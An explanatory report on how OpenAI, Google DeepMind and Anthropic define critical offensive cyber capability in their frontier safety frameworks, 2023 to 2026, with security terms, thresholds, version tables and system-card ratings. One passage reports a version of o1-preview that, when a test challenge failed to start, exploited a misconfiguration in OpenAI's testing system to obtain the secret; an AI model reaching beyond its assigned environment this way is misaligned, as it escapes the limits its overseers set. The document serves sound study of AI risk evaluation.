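# How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have defined critical offensive cyber capability, 2023 to 2026

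## Capability thresholds and the security terms they use

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to break into, disrupt or take control of computer systems without their owners' permission. General-purpose AI models now have a good deal of this capability, and the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models publish documents on how they will respond as it grows. Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised these documents.

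### An if-then rule

Under each framework, a developer whose model can do X must have safeguards Y in place before taking step Z. X is the capability threshold, a written description of what a model can do. Y might be training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring users, or guarding against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone who copies them run the model. Z is usually public release, though at the highest levels it can be further training. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) describe Google DeepMind's procedure in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The company identifies the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and calls this a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It tests models often enough to get warning before one reaches a CCL, and applies a mitigation plan when a model triggers that warning.

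Developers can tie safeguards to the computing power used in training, to estimated risk or to capability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, compares these options in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Risk is the right quantity to measure, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Capability is a compromise between the two, and the Forum found that it is the most common basis for cyber thresholds.

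A model's capability is distinct from the risk it poses. A model that can break into web browsers has that capability whether it sits on an isolated server or is available to any paying customer, but the risk is much greater in the second case. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI graded "risk" before and after mitigations by running the same tests on two versions of the model. It would deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after mitigation, and develop further only those that scored "high" or below. OpenAI later called this re-testing "flawed". Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), separate reports cover what the model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. A model can therefore count as High, the lower of OpenAI's two current levels, and still be sold. Google DeepMind similarly distinguishes inherent risk, which it assesses without mitigations,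 from the residual risk that remains once they are in place.

The companies also require safeguards at different stages. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one at Critical, the upper level, also needs them during development. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches the cyber CCL needs deployment mitigations only for release outside the company. Leaving aside security for the model weights, the same hacking ability could therefore halt training at OpenAI but not at Google DeepMind. Both companies allow themselves to relax their requirements somewhat if a competitor's comparable model is already available with weaker protection. OpenAI says it would announce any such adjustment and still keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

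Each developer assesses its own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, with or without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also applies "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" rather than relying on test scores alone. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the framework's new section on governance thin and outside accountability limited. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, has been able since April 2026 to request outside review of the company's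 risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. This review provides a check on Anthropic's reasoning, but the company still makes the initial assessment.

### From a browser bug to control of the computer

Most of the remaining terms come from computer security, and one example illustrates nearly all of them. A web browser has to open pages from strangers. Suppose its code has a mistake in how it handles some kind of page content. If an outsider could take advantage of the mistake, it is a vulnerability. On its own, it may only crash the browser. An exploit is the input or program that uses the vulnerability. In this example, it is a page that makes the browser run the attacker's instructions, which is called code execution.

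The attacker still has little access, because modern browsers process pages inside a sandbox, a compartment with so few permissions that code running there cannot read the user's files or install anything. Breaking out, called a sandbox escape, takes a second vulnerability and a second exploit. Controlling the host, meaning the whole computer, may take a third vulnerability, often in the operating system, and an exploit for it. Together these exploits form an exploit chain, which fails if any one of them fails.

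A model that achieves code execution but can't escape the sandbox has produced a real exploit but hasn't taken control of the computer. Whether it has crossed a threshold depends on which of those two outcomes the threshold describes, and on how finished the exploit must be. A proof of concept shows that an attack is possible, perhaps only once and on a test machine, while a functional exploit works on the target as people actually run it.

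A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, who have had zero days to fix it. Once someone discloses it, it becomes an N-day, where N is the number of days since disclosure. An existing exploit still works on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the update, but a model's success with an N-day reveals less about its abilities. Somebody else has already found the flaw, and the published fix often shows roughly where it was, so the model has demonstrated skill at exploitation but not discovery. Nearly every member company of the Frontier Model Forum treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major marker of danger.

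Attackers seldom want only to control one computer. To copy a company's customer records, for example, an attacker has to choose a way in, get from the first computer to others, find the records, avoid notice and carry the data out. An end-to-end operation runs from the starting instruction to that final objective. A complete browser chain would be one step in it, but an intruder with a stolen password might manage the whole operation without exploiting any software flaw. A model could therefore be skilled at finding zero-days without being skilled at running operations, or the reverse. OpenAI's cyber thresholds have joined versions of the two skills with "or", so either is enough to meet the threshold.

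### What "hardened" can mean

A hardened target is one with strong, current defences, but the term covers a wide range of them. The network of the company that holds the customer records could be hardened in the sense that its staff have installed every available security update, which protects against N-days but not against a carelessly chosen password. It could also be well configured, so that employees can open only the files their jobs require, logging in takes a second proof of identity, and a barrier separates the records from the office computers. Or it could have defenders on duty who notice an odd login at three in the morning and cut off the machine.

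The last of these, an active defender, changes the problem in kind because each failed attempt may reveal the attacker, who could keep retrying against a static network. A model that gets through a patched, well-configured network that nobody is monitoring has therefore beaten a hardened target only if "hardened" doesn't require active defense.

The frameworks barely define what counts as a hardened target. OpenAI's 2023 document used an iPhone attack that needs no click from the user to illustrate a hardened platform. That is a demanding standard, but it applies to a device rather than a network. OpenAI's 2025 thresholds refer to "reasonably hardened" targets at one level and "hardened" ones at the next, without defining either term. Meta's framework comes closer, giving "fully patched, MFA-protected" as its example of a corporate environment that follows best practice (MFA, or multi-factor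 authentication, requires a second proof of identity). That example covers updates and some configuration but not the people defending the network. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged "limited consensus" on what a security best practice is. Two developers could therefore agree on what a model did in a test but disagree on whether it met the threshold.

### Acting alone and helping a person

The Frontier Model Forum sorts its members' cyber thresholds into two broad kinds, uplift and autonomy. Uplift is how much more a human attacker can do with a model than without it. Autonomy means the model carries out an attack by itself. In the browser example, a model provides uplift if it saves a computer science graduate a month's work by explaining why an exploit keeps failing. It acts autonomously if it receives only the name of the browser and returns a working exploit chain.

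Autonomy and uplift require different tests. A tester can measure autonomy by giving a model a target and some tools and seeing how far it gets. Uplift is a comparison, so the tester needs to know who the person is and what help they would have had without the model. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI. Uplift may also vary with the attacker's skill, since advice that greatly helps a beginner could be useless to a professional. Most frameworks focus on beginners, as the Frontier Model Forum observed, and generally pass over the skilled, well-funded groups that could do the most harm. Developers also have to decide for themselves how much uplift is "significant" or "meaningful".

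In practice, a highly autonomous model also provides uplift, because anyone who can type the instruction gets the result. But a model that teaches people well may be very bad at running an attack itself. By 2026, autonomous capability was no longer speculative. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* cites a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that solved a complex simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body.

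"Acting alone" can mean that a model pursues a criminal's goal without step-by-step direction, or that it attacks something nobody asked it to attack. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for these cases. Against malicious users, it lists refusals, monitoring and giving access only to trusted people. Those measures are not much use when the user is innocent and the model attacks unprompted. For that case, OpenAI plans human and automated oversight of the model's actions and limits on what it can reach.

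### Ruling a model in and ruling it out

A single success shows that a model can build the browser chain. Failures are weaker evidence that it cannot, because they may result from poor instructions, a missing tool, too little time or a model trained to refuse. Suppose a model fails 20 independent attempts. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, this rules out only true success rates above about 14 per cent. At 14 per cent, an attacker who also made 20 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also applies only to the set-up tested. Someone may later build better software around the same model and raise the rate, which is why OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

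In October 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its past evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought there was little risk that it had underestimated the models as a result. In February 2026 the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. That threshold does not concern hacking, but the same difficulty arises whenever models get close to a threshold.

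Showing that a model has reached a threshold can also be difficult. One success is conclusive only if the threshold requires just one. If it requires exploits across many systems, a single browser exploit chain is only partial evidence. Success on an undefended network also doesn't show whether the model would succeed on a defended one.

Wrongly concluding that a model is below a threshold is still the more dangerous error within these frameworks, because it ends the process. Google DeepMind considers a model acceptable for further development and deployment if it has reached none of its critical capability levels (CCLs). It sets alert thresholds slightly below the CCLs so that a warning comes before a model reaches one. A developer can also take precautions without waiting for proof. OpenAI told Axios, in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), that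 it was planning "as though each new model" could reach High in cybersecurity. Such safeguards can hinder defenders as well as attackers, since the people who repair browsers need the same abilities as the people who attack them.

### Versions of the three frameworks

A verdict on whether a model meets a threshold makes sense only against the version of the company's framework in force at the time. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions, ending with 3.1. Anthropic had reached version 3.3 by late May 2026. The Frontier Model Forum was still reproducing OpenAI's April 2025 thresholds in February 2026.

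| Date | Developer and version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI Beta | First version, with four risk levels |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | First version, built on CCLs |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Longer interval between evaluations |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Recommended security level for each CCL |
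| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Two levels only, High and Critical |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Narrower scope for one security standard |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Sharper CCL definitions |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Complete rewrite; regular risk reports |
| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clearer AI research threshold |
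| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Lower "tracked" levels, none of them for cyber |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Trust may request outside review |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised chemical and biological weapons threshold |

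## December 2023: OpenAI's first four-level cyber scale

The first edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, covered four kinds of catastrophic risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI counted a risk as catastrophic if it could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. Each kind had a table defining four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, with a short rationale for each definition. The cyber table dealt with using a model to disrupt the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, which means reading private data, making unauthorized changes, or putting a system out of action.

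OpenAI called the levels "speculative" and intended to update them frequently. However, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), it first revised the framework in April 2025, sixteen months after publishing it. The cyber ratings that OpenAI published before then therefore use the 2023 wording.

### Low and Medium: help for a human operator

OpenAI rated a model Low if any help it gave attackers mattered only for non-programming work, such as translation, data analysis or picking out the useful parts of confidential documents, and if it could not meaningfully carry out parts of an attack itself. Those parts included turning a known exploit into an attack, exploiting a system without seeing its inner workings ("black-box exploitation"), acting on reasoning about a target's defences, and moving from computer to computer through a hardened target in pursuit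 of a goal. OpenAI accepted that non-programming work slows attackers considerably, but didn't think it took much specialised skill, since someone with good English and a general grasp of politics or technology can summarise a stack of emails.

OpenAI left vulnerability discovery off that list because, it reasoned, the harm at this stage comes from building an exploit and using it against a target, not from identifying individual flaws. A model could therefore point out any number of flaws in source code and remain at Low, provided it could not exploit them. That is a reasonable view of a weak model, since its lists of flaws are at least as useful to the people who maintain the software as to attackers. Discovery is included at High and Critical, where the model has to "identify" exploits as well as develop them.

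A model reached Medium when it raised the productivity of people running cyber operations past "an efficiency threshold", such as more than 2x time saved. The relevant tasks again included developing known exploits and exploiting systems from outside, along with finding valuable information, staying undetected and reacting to a defender. OpenAI reasoned that carrying out an attack takes a scarce skill that people generally learn from experience, so a model that speeds up or stands in for a professional would increase the number of attacks or improve them. OpenAI also had in mind less skilled groups, some possibly working for states, that rely on phishing and purchased tools.

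If an operator needs ten hours to turn a published exploit into a working attack, a model that cuts this to four hours meets the example figure, but one that cuts it to six does not. The second model isn't Low either, because its help with programming is clearly meaningful, so the table had no level for it. OpenAI was also free to choose a different figure, since this one was only an example.

Medium measures uplift, while both routes to High require the model to work without human intervention. A model that helps people enormously but needs their help to work therefore can't rate above Medium. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, written that December, the blogger thezvi imagined a GPT-5 that would let many people with ordinary technical skill carry out high-value exploits they could never have managed before, as long as they kept helping the model. OpenAI's rules would have allowed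 the release of such a model because it falls short of High. thezvi thought the case for releasing it was far from obvious, and took this as a sign that the threshold for High might be too high.

### High and Critical: the model on its own

A model reached High if, equipped with tools, it could find and develop proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets, possibly with new techniques. It also reached High if it could carry out a cyber operation from end to end when given a detailed strategy.

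OpenAI came closest to explaining what it meant by "hardened" in its rationale for the exploit criterion. It wrote that high-value exploits are generally for hardened platforms, are scarce, and are easy to turn into a finished product. Its example was the no-click iPhone attack. It contrasted such exploits with weaker abilities that people can already buy cheaply on exploit markets and that wouldn't relieve any real shortage among attackers. By this reasoning, whether a target is hardened depends partly on how rare and expensive working exploits for it are. A model that could produce these exploits would be useful to attackers of many skill levels.

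The operations limb is harder to interpret, because OpenAI required the operations to involve "the above tasks" but didn't say which tasks it meant. If it meant developing the high-value exploits in the exploit limb, the operations limb adds almost nothing, since a model able to run such operations could already build the exploits. More probably it meant the tasks in the Medium row, such as lateral movement and staying undetected. A model could then reach High by carrying out a good plan against an ordinary corporate network with known exploits, and the target might not need to be hardened.

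The Critical level has stronger versions of the same two criteria. The exploit criterion describes a model that, again working alone, builds functional zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects". The operations criterion describes a model that devises a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and executes it end to end, given only a high-level goal.

| | High | Critical |
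|---|---|---|
| Exploit limb: what the model produces | Proofs of concept | Functional zero-day exploits |
| Exploit limb: which exploits | High-value ones | All severity levels |
| Exploit limb: which targets | Hardened targets | All software projects |
| Operations limb: what the user supplies | A detailed strategy | A high-level goal |
| Operations limb: what the model supplies | Execution | A novel strategy and its execution |
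| Operations limb: which targets | Unclear | Hardened targets |

Under the exploit criterion, a proof of concept on a test phone is enough for High, while Critical requires a functional exploit and the ability to produce one for everything else. Under the operations criterion, the levels differ in who plans the attack. To steal a company's customer records, an attacker might tell a High model which employee to target, which server to reach and how to get the data out. A Critical model would be told only to obtain the records, and would have to invent an approach that defenders hadn't seen before. OpenAI considered novel operations the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. They might involve new zero-days or new ways of directing the computers an attacker has broken into, known as command and control.

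thezvi thought the two levels sat very close together, and remarked that a model meeting both limbs of High would be almost at Critical. That seems right for the operations limb. A model that can already build exploits for hardened targets and run long operations lacks only the ability to plan them. It is much less convincing for the exploit limb, where the distance between some hardened targets and all software is enormous.

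### "All software projects"

Taken literally, the exploit part of the Critical definition is impossible for any model to meet. The model would need working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, for every software project in existence. Some software has no flaw to exploit, such as a short program that adds two numbers and accepts no input from strangers, and many larger programs presumably have minor flaws but no severe ones. One such program would be enough to keep any model below Critical.

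A more generous reading is that the model must find an exploit wherever one is possible. This standard is coherent, but nobody could confirm that a model had met it, because nobody has a complete list of flaws to check its findings against. Testing a sample wouldn't confirm it either. If a model broke all of 100 randomly chosen vulnerable projects, testers could be 95 per cent confident only that it would succeed on at least 97 per cent of such projects, which allows for about 30,000 failures in a million.

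Judging by its rationale, OpenAI was mainly worried about breadth. It wrote that exploits for all software would lead to catastrophe "from unilateral actors", who could hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. But a model could do damage on that scale long before it could exploit all software. Within weeks of publication, thezvi made much the same complaint and proposed replacing "all software projects" with "a majority of" or "a substantial percentage of" them. OpenAI eventually dropped the phrase, and since April 2025 its framework has referred to "many hardened real-world critical systems".

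Until then, the operations limb was the only realistic way for a model to reach Critical. It doesn't include the word "all", but it also doesn't specify how many hardened targets the model must be able to attack or how well defended they must be. thezvi read it as covering every hardened target and wanted the word "many" added. OpenAI kept the original wording and still applied it to a new model in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

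### What each level required

OpenAI based its rules for release and further training on a model's score after mitigation. A model that tested at High without safeguards could continue in training, but OpenAI had to lower its score to Medium before deploying it. Releasing it only to trusted parties could count as a mitigation. If a model tested at Critical, safeguards had to lower its score to High before training could continue, and to Medium before release. The highest score in any category set the overall rating, so a cyber rating could block a release by itself.

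The framework let OpenAI release a model rated Medium on the same terms as one rated Low, so no release decision depended on the difference. *GPT-4o System Card*, an August 2024 online commentary named after the OpenAI document it discusses, called the High thresholds "alarmingly high" and argued that the Medium ones "don't matter at all". The second claim is accurate as a description of the deployment rule, but in practice OpenAI did cite Medium ratings as a reason for strengthening its monitoring and other safeguards.

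OpenAI based its requirements for security against theft on a model's score before mitigation, because someone who steals a model's weights can strip out its safeguards. Once a model reached High on that measure, or OpenAI forecast that it would, the company had to tighten security, for example by limiting access to a list of named people or running the model only in restricted environments. At Critical, OpenAI also wanted "dependable evidence" that the model wouldn't begin Critical-level tasks unless someone explicitly told it to.

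OpenAI illustrated the development rule with a hypothetical cyber case. Its staff discover a much better prompting technique, and new projections have the next model reaching Critical by the time its training finishes in six months. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive fast-track their approval of the forecast. OpenAI stops training until mitigations can hold the model at High or below, and strengthens security against anyone new who might try to steal the model. Outside auditors then check the mitigations before training takes the model to Critical.

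thezvi objected that a rule against developing a Critical model further comes too late, because by then the company has already made one. The forecasting provision answers part of this, since in OpenAI's example the pause comes months before the model crosses the line. But the example ends with OpenAI training the model past that line, on the strength of mitigations that it believes will hold. thezvi wanted the company to stop whenever further training might produce a model that was Critical before mitigation, and OpenAI never accepted that rule. It would also be hard to apply to the exploit limb, given that nobody could tell when a model had met it.

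### The verdicts, August 2024 to February 2025

The framework came with a sample scorecard that rated cybersecurity Low, but OpenAI labelled it an illustration and left its test results as placeholders. thezvi presumed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, would score Medium. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) rated GPT-4o, a later and generally stronger model, Low because it didn't advance "real world vulnerability exploitation capabilities" enough to reach Medium.

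The evidence came from capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which a contestant recovers a secret piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI used sets of more than a hundred, graded as high-school, collegiate or professional level, and gave the model standard hacking tools and ten or twelve attempts at each challenge. It didn't use the high-school results to assess risk.

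The rating stayed at Low for OpenAI's first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) covered o1-preview and o1-mini in its September edition and the full o1 in its December edition. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gave the same result in almost the same sentence. Operator, a model that uses a web browser by controlling the cursor and keyboard, took over GPT-4o's Low rating without a new cyber test. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) explains that the company thought this kind of browsing could plausibly affect only its tests for biological tools and autonomous replication.

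| Date | Model | Cyber level | Collegiate challenges solved | Professional challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Low | 0% | 1% |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (final version) | Low | 0% | 7.3% |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | Low | 0% | 3.9% |
| December 2024 | o1 | Low | 13% | 13% |
| January 2025 | Operator | Low | No new test | No new test |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Low | 21% | 21% |
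| February 2025 | Deep research (without browsing) | Medium | 55% | 47% |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | Low | 16% | 2% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because OpenAI changed its methods and some of the challenges. When it retested o1-preview for the December card, the collegiate score was 25 per cent instead of zero.

OpenAI matched certain test results, which it called "indicators", to possible risk levels in advance. When a model met or approached an indicator, the Safety Advisory Group examined the evidence more closely and decided the level. The ratings roughly show where the Medium indicator lay. Models that solved up to 25 per cent of collegiate and 21 per cent of professional challenges were rated Low, while solving 55 and 47 per cent was enough for Medium.

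None of this measured how much time a model saves a human operator, which is what the definition of Medium describes. The sample scorecard had sketched tests closer to that, such as comparing how many bugs security professionals found with and without GPT's help, or how much higher contestants scored in a hacking competition when they used it. The system cards instead report what a model achieved alone. That makes some sense as a substitute, because a model that can't solve student exercises is unlikely to double a professional's speed at the hardest parts of an attack. But such a model could well double the speed of the easier parts, which may be why thezvi expected GPT-4 to be at Medium, whereas OpenAI placed its successor at Low.

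One episode in the September tests shows how much the rating depended on interpretation. A fault prevented a challenge from starting, but a version of o1-preview without safety training got the secret text anyway by exploiting a misconfiguration in OpenAI's testing system. OpenAI described the behaviour as benign troubleshooting, though it also saw elements of power seeking in it. The model had found its own way to a goal through a system it hadn't been set to attack, which looks something like the goal-directed movement that a Low model supposedly couldn't manage. However, the definition specified movement on hardened targets, which hardly describes a misconfigured system, and the rating stayed at Low.

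In February 2025, deep research, a version of OpenAI's o3 model built to browse the web and compile reports, became the first model to reach Medium for cybersecurity. With browsing, it solved 91 per cent of collegiate and 70 per cent of professional challenges, but it solved some of them by finding published solutions online. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* reports that the apparent benefit of browsing disappeared once the company removed the affected attempts. The model fell short of the High indicator even with those attempts included.

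OpenAI acknowledged that such exercises reveal little about real attacks. The contestant knows that a vulnerability exists, gets a hint, and has one well-defined task with little or nothing at risk, whereas a real intruder has to link several vulnerabilities over a long operation, evade defences and work out which weaknesses matter. The exploit part of the definition of High also requires hardened targets, and the exercises use systems made vulnerable on purpose, so no score could have shown that a model met this part of the definition. The exercises were more useful for ruling that out, since a model that fails nearly a third of professional exercises probably can't produce iPhone exploits by itself. For the operations part, OpenAI planned to build a realistic simulated network and test whether models could carry out complete operations there, such as stealing data or deploying ransomware.

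The rating returned to Low the same month with GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes it as the company's largest language model but not a frontier one, and GPT-4.5 scored below deep research on both sets of challenges. No model in this series came near the cyber limits on release or training. OpenAI gave the o1 models and o3-mini the same rating before and after mitigation "to err on the side of caution". Its next reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, came under the revised framework, and the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported only that they did not reach High.

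## May 2024 to 2026: Google DeepMind's cyber autonomy and cyber uplift levels

Google DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, five months after OpenAI's first cyber scale. It started with the attacker and how far a model would lower the skill or money an attack takes, whereas OpenAI had based its upper levels on the difficulty of the target and how much of the attack a model could complete. Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks its framework addressed as "beyond the reach of present-day models" and said it expected the framework to change significantly. Over the next two years, the company changed the kind of attacker it had in mind, added and then removed a numerical cost threshold, and reduced its two cyber levels to one.

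### The wording in each version

Each level is a single sentence, which the company rewrote in version 2.0 and again in version 3.0.

| Version | Cyber autonomy level 1 | Cyber enablement (later uplift) level 1 | Recommended security for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | "Capable of fully automating opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture" | "Capable of enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", such as ones that "disrupt critical national infrastructure" | None assigned yet |
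| 2.0, February 2025 | Can "drastically reduce the cost", for example "through full automation", of "end-to-end cyberattacks on organizations with a limited security posture" | "Can be used to significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks", with "overall cost/resource reductions of an order of magnitude or more" | Level 2 |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No such level | "Provides sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to produce "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Level 2 |
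| 3.1, April 2026 | No such level | Same wording as 3.0 | Level 2+ |

In version 1.0, the autonomy level covered fully automated, opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the uplift level covered severe attacks by people with little skill. An opportunistic attacker takes whichever victims are easy, so a model at the autonomy level might work through thousands of small firms unsupervised and break into the ones with poor defences. Google DeepMind acknowledged that people with limited expertise could already attack such organisations, but it was worried that automation would make each attack much cheaper and allow far more of them.

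The enablement level covered models that could help an amateur carry out a much more severe attack, such as shutting down part of a power grid. Such attacks take expertise at every stage, from scouting the target to doing the damage, and the company thought a model good at writing, programming and using tools might get an amateur past the hard stages. A model could reach this level without acting alone, for example by coaching the amateur for weeks. In judging either level, the company also counted abilities that someone could foreseeably add through further training or software built around the model.

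These definitions did not cover the help a model might give to professional attackers. If a model let an experienced criminal group mount three times as many severe attacks but was no help to amateurs, it would have reached neither level, unless it could also fully automate the easy attacks.

Version 2.0, dated 4 February 2025, filled that gap. Google DeepMind renamed enablement "uplift" and removed the reference to amateurs from the definition. In explaining the new level, it referred to "fairly well-resourced threat actors" who could attack critical businesses, governments or national infrastructure for less money, and so might do it more often. The new definition also required the model to cut the overall cost of an attack to a tenth or less of what the same attack would cost with the AI technology and tools of 2024.

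The fixed date matters because, with a moving baseline, a series of small improvements could greatly reduce the cost of an attack without any one model reaching the level. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without AI and $800,000 with 2024 tools. A new model that brings the cost down to $80,000 reaches the level, even if a rival's model had already brought it down to $100,000. If the baseline were the best tools now available, the new model would be compared with the rival's $100,000, and its improvement could pass as minor.

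Google DeepMind also defined "high impact". An attack qualified if it stole or deleted sensitive information, or disrupted key systems, at an organisation with a strong security posture. It also qualified if it had predictable, large-scale effects on critical national infrastructure. This is the closest the company has come to defining a hardened target, though "strong" is no more precise than "hardened".

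The autonomy level changed less. Full automation became one example of how a model might reduce the cost of an attack, so a model that needed a person to approve each break-in could now qualify. Google DeepMind removed the word "opportunistic" and added "end-to-end", giving stealing critical information and disabling key systems as examples of where an attack might end. The cost reduction had to be drastic, but the company gave no figure for this level.

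In version 3.0, dated 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind dropped the autonomy level, the tenfold figure and the explanation of "high impact". It kept one uplift level, which a model reaches if its help would add expected harm on a severe scale. The company also changed the baseline from 2024 AI tools to no generative AI. That makes the comparison somewhat easier to satisfy, because any help that 2024 models gave now counts.

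### What the autonomy level had covered

Removing the autonomy level makes little difference for attacks on strong targets, since a highly autonomous model also provides uplift, but it matters for attacks on weak ones. If a model let one criminal extort 5,000 dental practices in a month, at a cost of $50,000 to each, it would almost certainly have reached the autonomy level under version 1.0 or 2.0, regardless of the total damage. Under version 3.0, the total of $250 million has to count as severe, and the attacks also have to count as "high impact". If that phrase still means what it meant in version 2.0, they don't, because dental practices are neither strongly defended nor critical national infrastructure, and the model would stay below the uplift level however many practices were attacked. The current wording also allows a looser reading, in which many small attacks add up to one large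 one.

The cyber level also does not cover models that launch attacks on their own initiative. Google DeepMind classes cyber risk as misuse, meaning people using a model's capabilities to do harm. A separate part of the framework covers models that undermine human control. In version 3.0, that part was exploratory and had no binding rules on when the risk was acceptable. A model that broke into a computer to help it finish an innocent task would therefore be an issue for that part, even if the break-in took the same skills as an attack directed by a person.

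### What it takes to show that a model has crossed

Google DeepMind's thresholds have required different kinds of evidence from OpenAI's, and that evidence has become harder to collect with each version. OpenAI's threshold is based on target difficulty, so testers can set up a target and see whether the model gets in. They may disagree about whether the target was hard enough, but they can easily observe the result.

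Version 1.0 refers to an amateur, so testing a model against it requires an experiment on people. Researchers could recruit beginners, give half of them the model and the other half ordinary search engines, and ask them all to attack a replica of a well-defended system. But severe attacks are rare even among experts, so most of these experiments would end with no successes in either group. If none of 30 beginners succeeded with the model's help, the true success rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which would be alarming if thousands of people were trying. Researchers also can't build a full replica of some targets, such as a national power grid.

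Applying a cost threshold requires estimating the cost of each stage of an attack. For example, an attack might cost $1 million with 2024 tools: $600,000 for finding flaws and building exploits, $250,000 for moving through the network undetected, and $150,000 for everything else. A model that did all the exploit work at no cost would cut the total to $400,000, a 2.5-fold reduction, well short of the tenfold reduction needed to reach the level. The model would also have to cut the remaining costs by three quarters.

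A model that removes a share *s* of the total cost reduces it by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*), so a tenfold reduction requires *s* to be at least 0.9. This makes the threshold hard to reach and fairly easy to rule out. If a model gives no help with work that makes up more than a tenth of the cost, it can't have reached the level, however well it does the rest. A test of one skill, such as exploit development, could therefore show that a model was below the level if the model lacked that skill and the skill made up enough of the cost, but it couldn't show that a model had reached the level.

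Expected harm is even harder to estimate. A simple version multiplies the number of attempted attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success causes. Suppose criminals make 20 serious attempts a year on some kind of infrastructure, 1 per cent succeed, and each success causes $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If a model doubles the number of attempts and triples the chance of success, the expected harm rises to $1.2 billion a year, an increase of $1 billion.

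Tests can provide some evidence about an attack's chance of success, but whether a model reaches the threshold depends just as much on how many criminals use it and how quickly victims recover, which tests can't measure. Google DeepMind also hasn't put a figure on "severe", so it is unclear from the framework whether an extra $1 billion a year would be enough. The same model could be above the threshold in spring and below it by autumn if hospitals and utilities improved their defences over the summer.

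Putting harm into the definition tied the threshold to what Google DeepMind cares about. In version 2.0 the company admitted that it was "not clear to what extent CCLs might translate to harm" in the real world. A threefold saving on a popular attack could do far more damage than a tenfold saving on one that almost nobody wants to carry out. But the change also brought back the forecasting that capability thresholds are meant to avoid.

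Detailed scenarios are one way to connect tests to harm. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that each scenario specify the attacker, the vulnerabilities and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Companies can then identify the steps that currently hold attackers back and test whether a model removes these bottlenecks. In the $1 million example, the obvious bottleneck is exploit development. Using scenarios makes the forecasting more disciplined, but someone still has to choose them and estimate the damage. Google DeepMind accepts that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

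### Alert thresholds

Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds on tests it calls early warning evaluations. The term "alert threshold" dates from version 2.0, but version 1.0 described the same mechanism more precisely, calling it a "pass" condition.

In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and every time their "effective compute" grew sixfold. Effective compute is a single measure that combines a model's size, training data and computing power with improvements in algorithms. A sixfold increase corresponds very roughly to a model two to two and a half times as large. The tests had to be easy enough that a model would pass them before it came within one such step of the critical capability level (CCL).

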